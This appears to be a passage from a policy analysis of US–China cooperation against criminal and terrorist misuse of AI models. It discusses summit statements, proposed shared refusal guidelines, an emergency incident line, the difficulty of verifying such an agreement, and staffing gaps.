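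The leaders still met warmly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. The difference matters because an air-defence system may have to fire at an incoming missile before an officer can react. Either version goes beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but like that statement, it concerns the two countries' armed forces and not terrorists or criminals.

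In the same interview Bessent said staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The shared interest in stopping others

One argument for American and Chinese cooperation against non-state groups is that neither government gains when a gang acquires a model that can hack into hospitals. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings essays, adds that each country's precautions do little without the other's. If American companies made their models refuse every request for attack code and Chinese companies did not, a gang in a third country would use a Chinese model, and could attack Chicago or Shanghai with it. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes common guidelines on what models must refuse.

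He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to have an emergency line in case criminals disguise the origin of an attack. If a gang routed an attack on an American power company through servers in China, officials in Washington might think Beijing had ordered it. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the Americans believed what Beijing told them.

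Zheng compares the problem with nuclear terrorism. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to keep nuclear material from private groups, and each had its own institutions guard it. Zheng doubts such controls can work for AI, which is easy to copy and already in commercial use. He therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree to forbid a few uses, then bring in other countries through the United Nations. He opposes "comprehensive technology denial regimes", and his colleague Qi Haotian worries that broad limits would hold back developing countries. Both men favour a form of non-proliferation that would leave China free to develop AI.

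### The obstacles

Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping such an agreement. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that let satellites count missiles. Sullivan adds that the same model can advance medical research and help someone kill, so officials cannot simply ban the dangerous ones. A narrow agreement would be easier to check. If China promised that its companies' models would refuse to help with nerve gas, American testers could download the open models and test whether they refuse.

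Sharing information is risky. If an American official tells Beijing exactly how a gang got a model to write attack code, Chinese intelligence learns the method too. The names of suspects and the times of attacks would be safer to exchange, though less useful to the engineers who have to fix the model. It is also hard to tell private hackers from state hackers. China-linked groups used Claude to attack foreign governments in 2025, and if Washington asked Beijing for help against such a group, it might be asking the government that employs the hackers.

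Each side also wants something that the other has been unwilling to give. China could help most against criminals by delaying the release of models that are good at finding software flaws, but open release has won its companies customers around the world. China wants chips and an end to American controls. According to American press accounts collected in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump has put off some tougher limits and told reporters that it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. If chips and AI safety are negotiated together, each government may withhold cooperation on safety to get better terms.

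Finally, both governments need staff to do the work between summits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions. Both governments have scientists who can test models. On the American side, however, the treasury secretary runs the talks, Jay Clayton's task force is still designing a system for companies to report incidents, and the NSC directorate that would once have prepared the negotiating position no longer exists. The White House announced the incident channel without explaining which incidents would justify using it. If a gang locked up hospital computers in Ohio with the help of an open Chinese model, officials in Washington would first have to decide whether the attack qualified.
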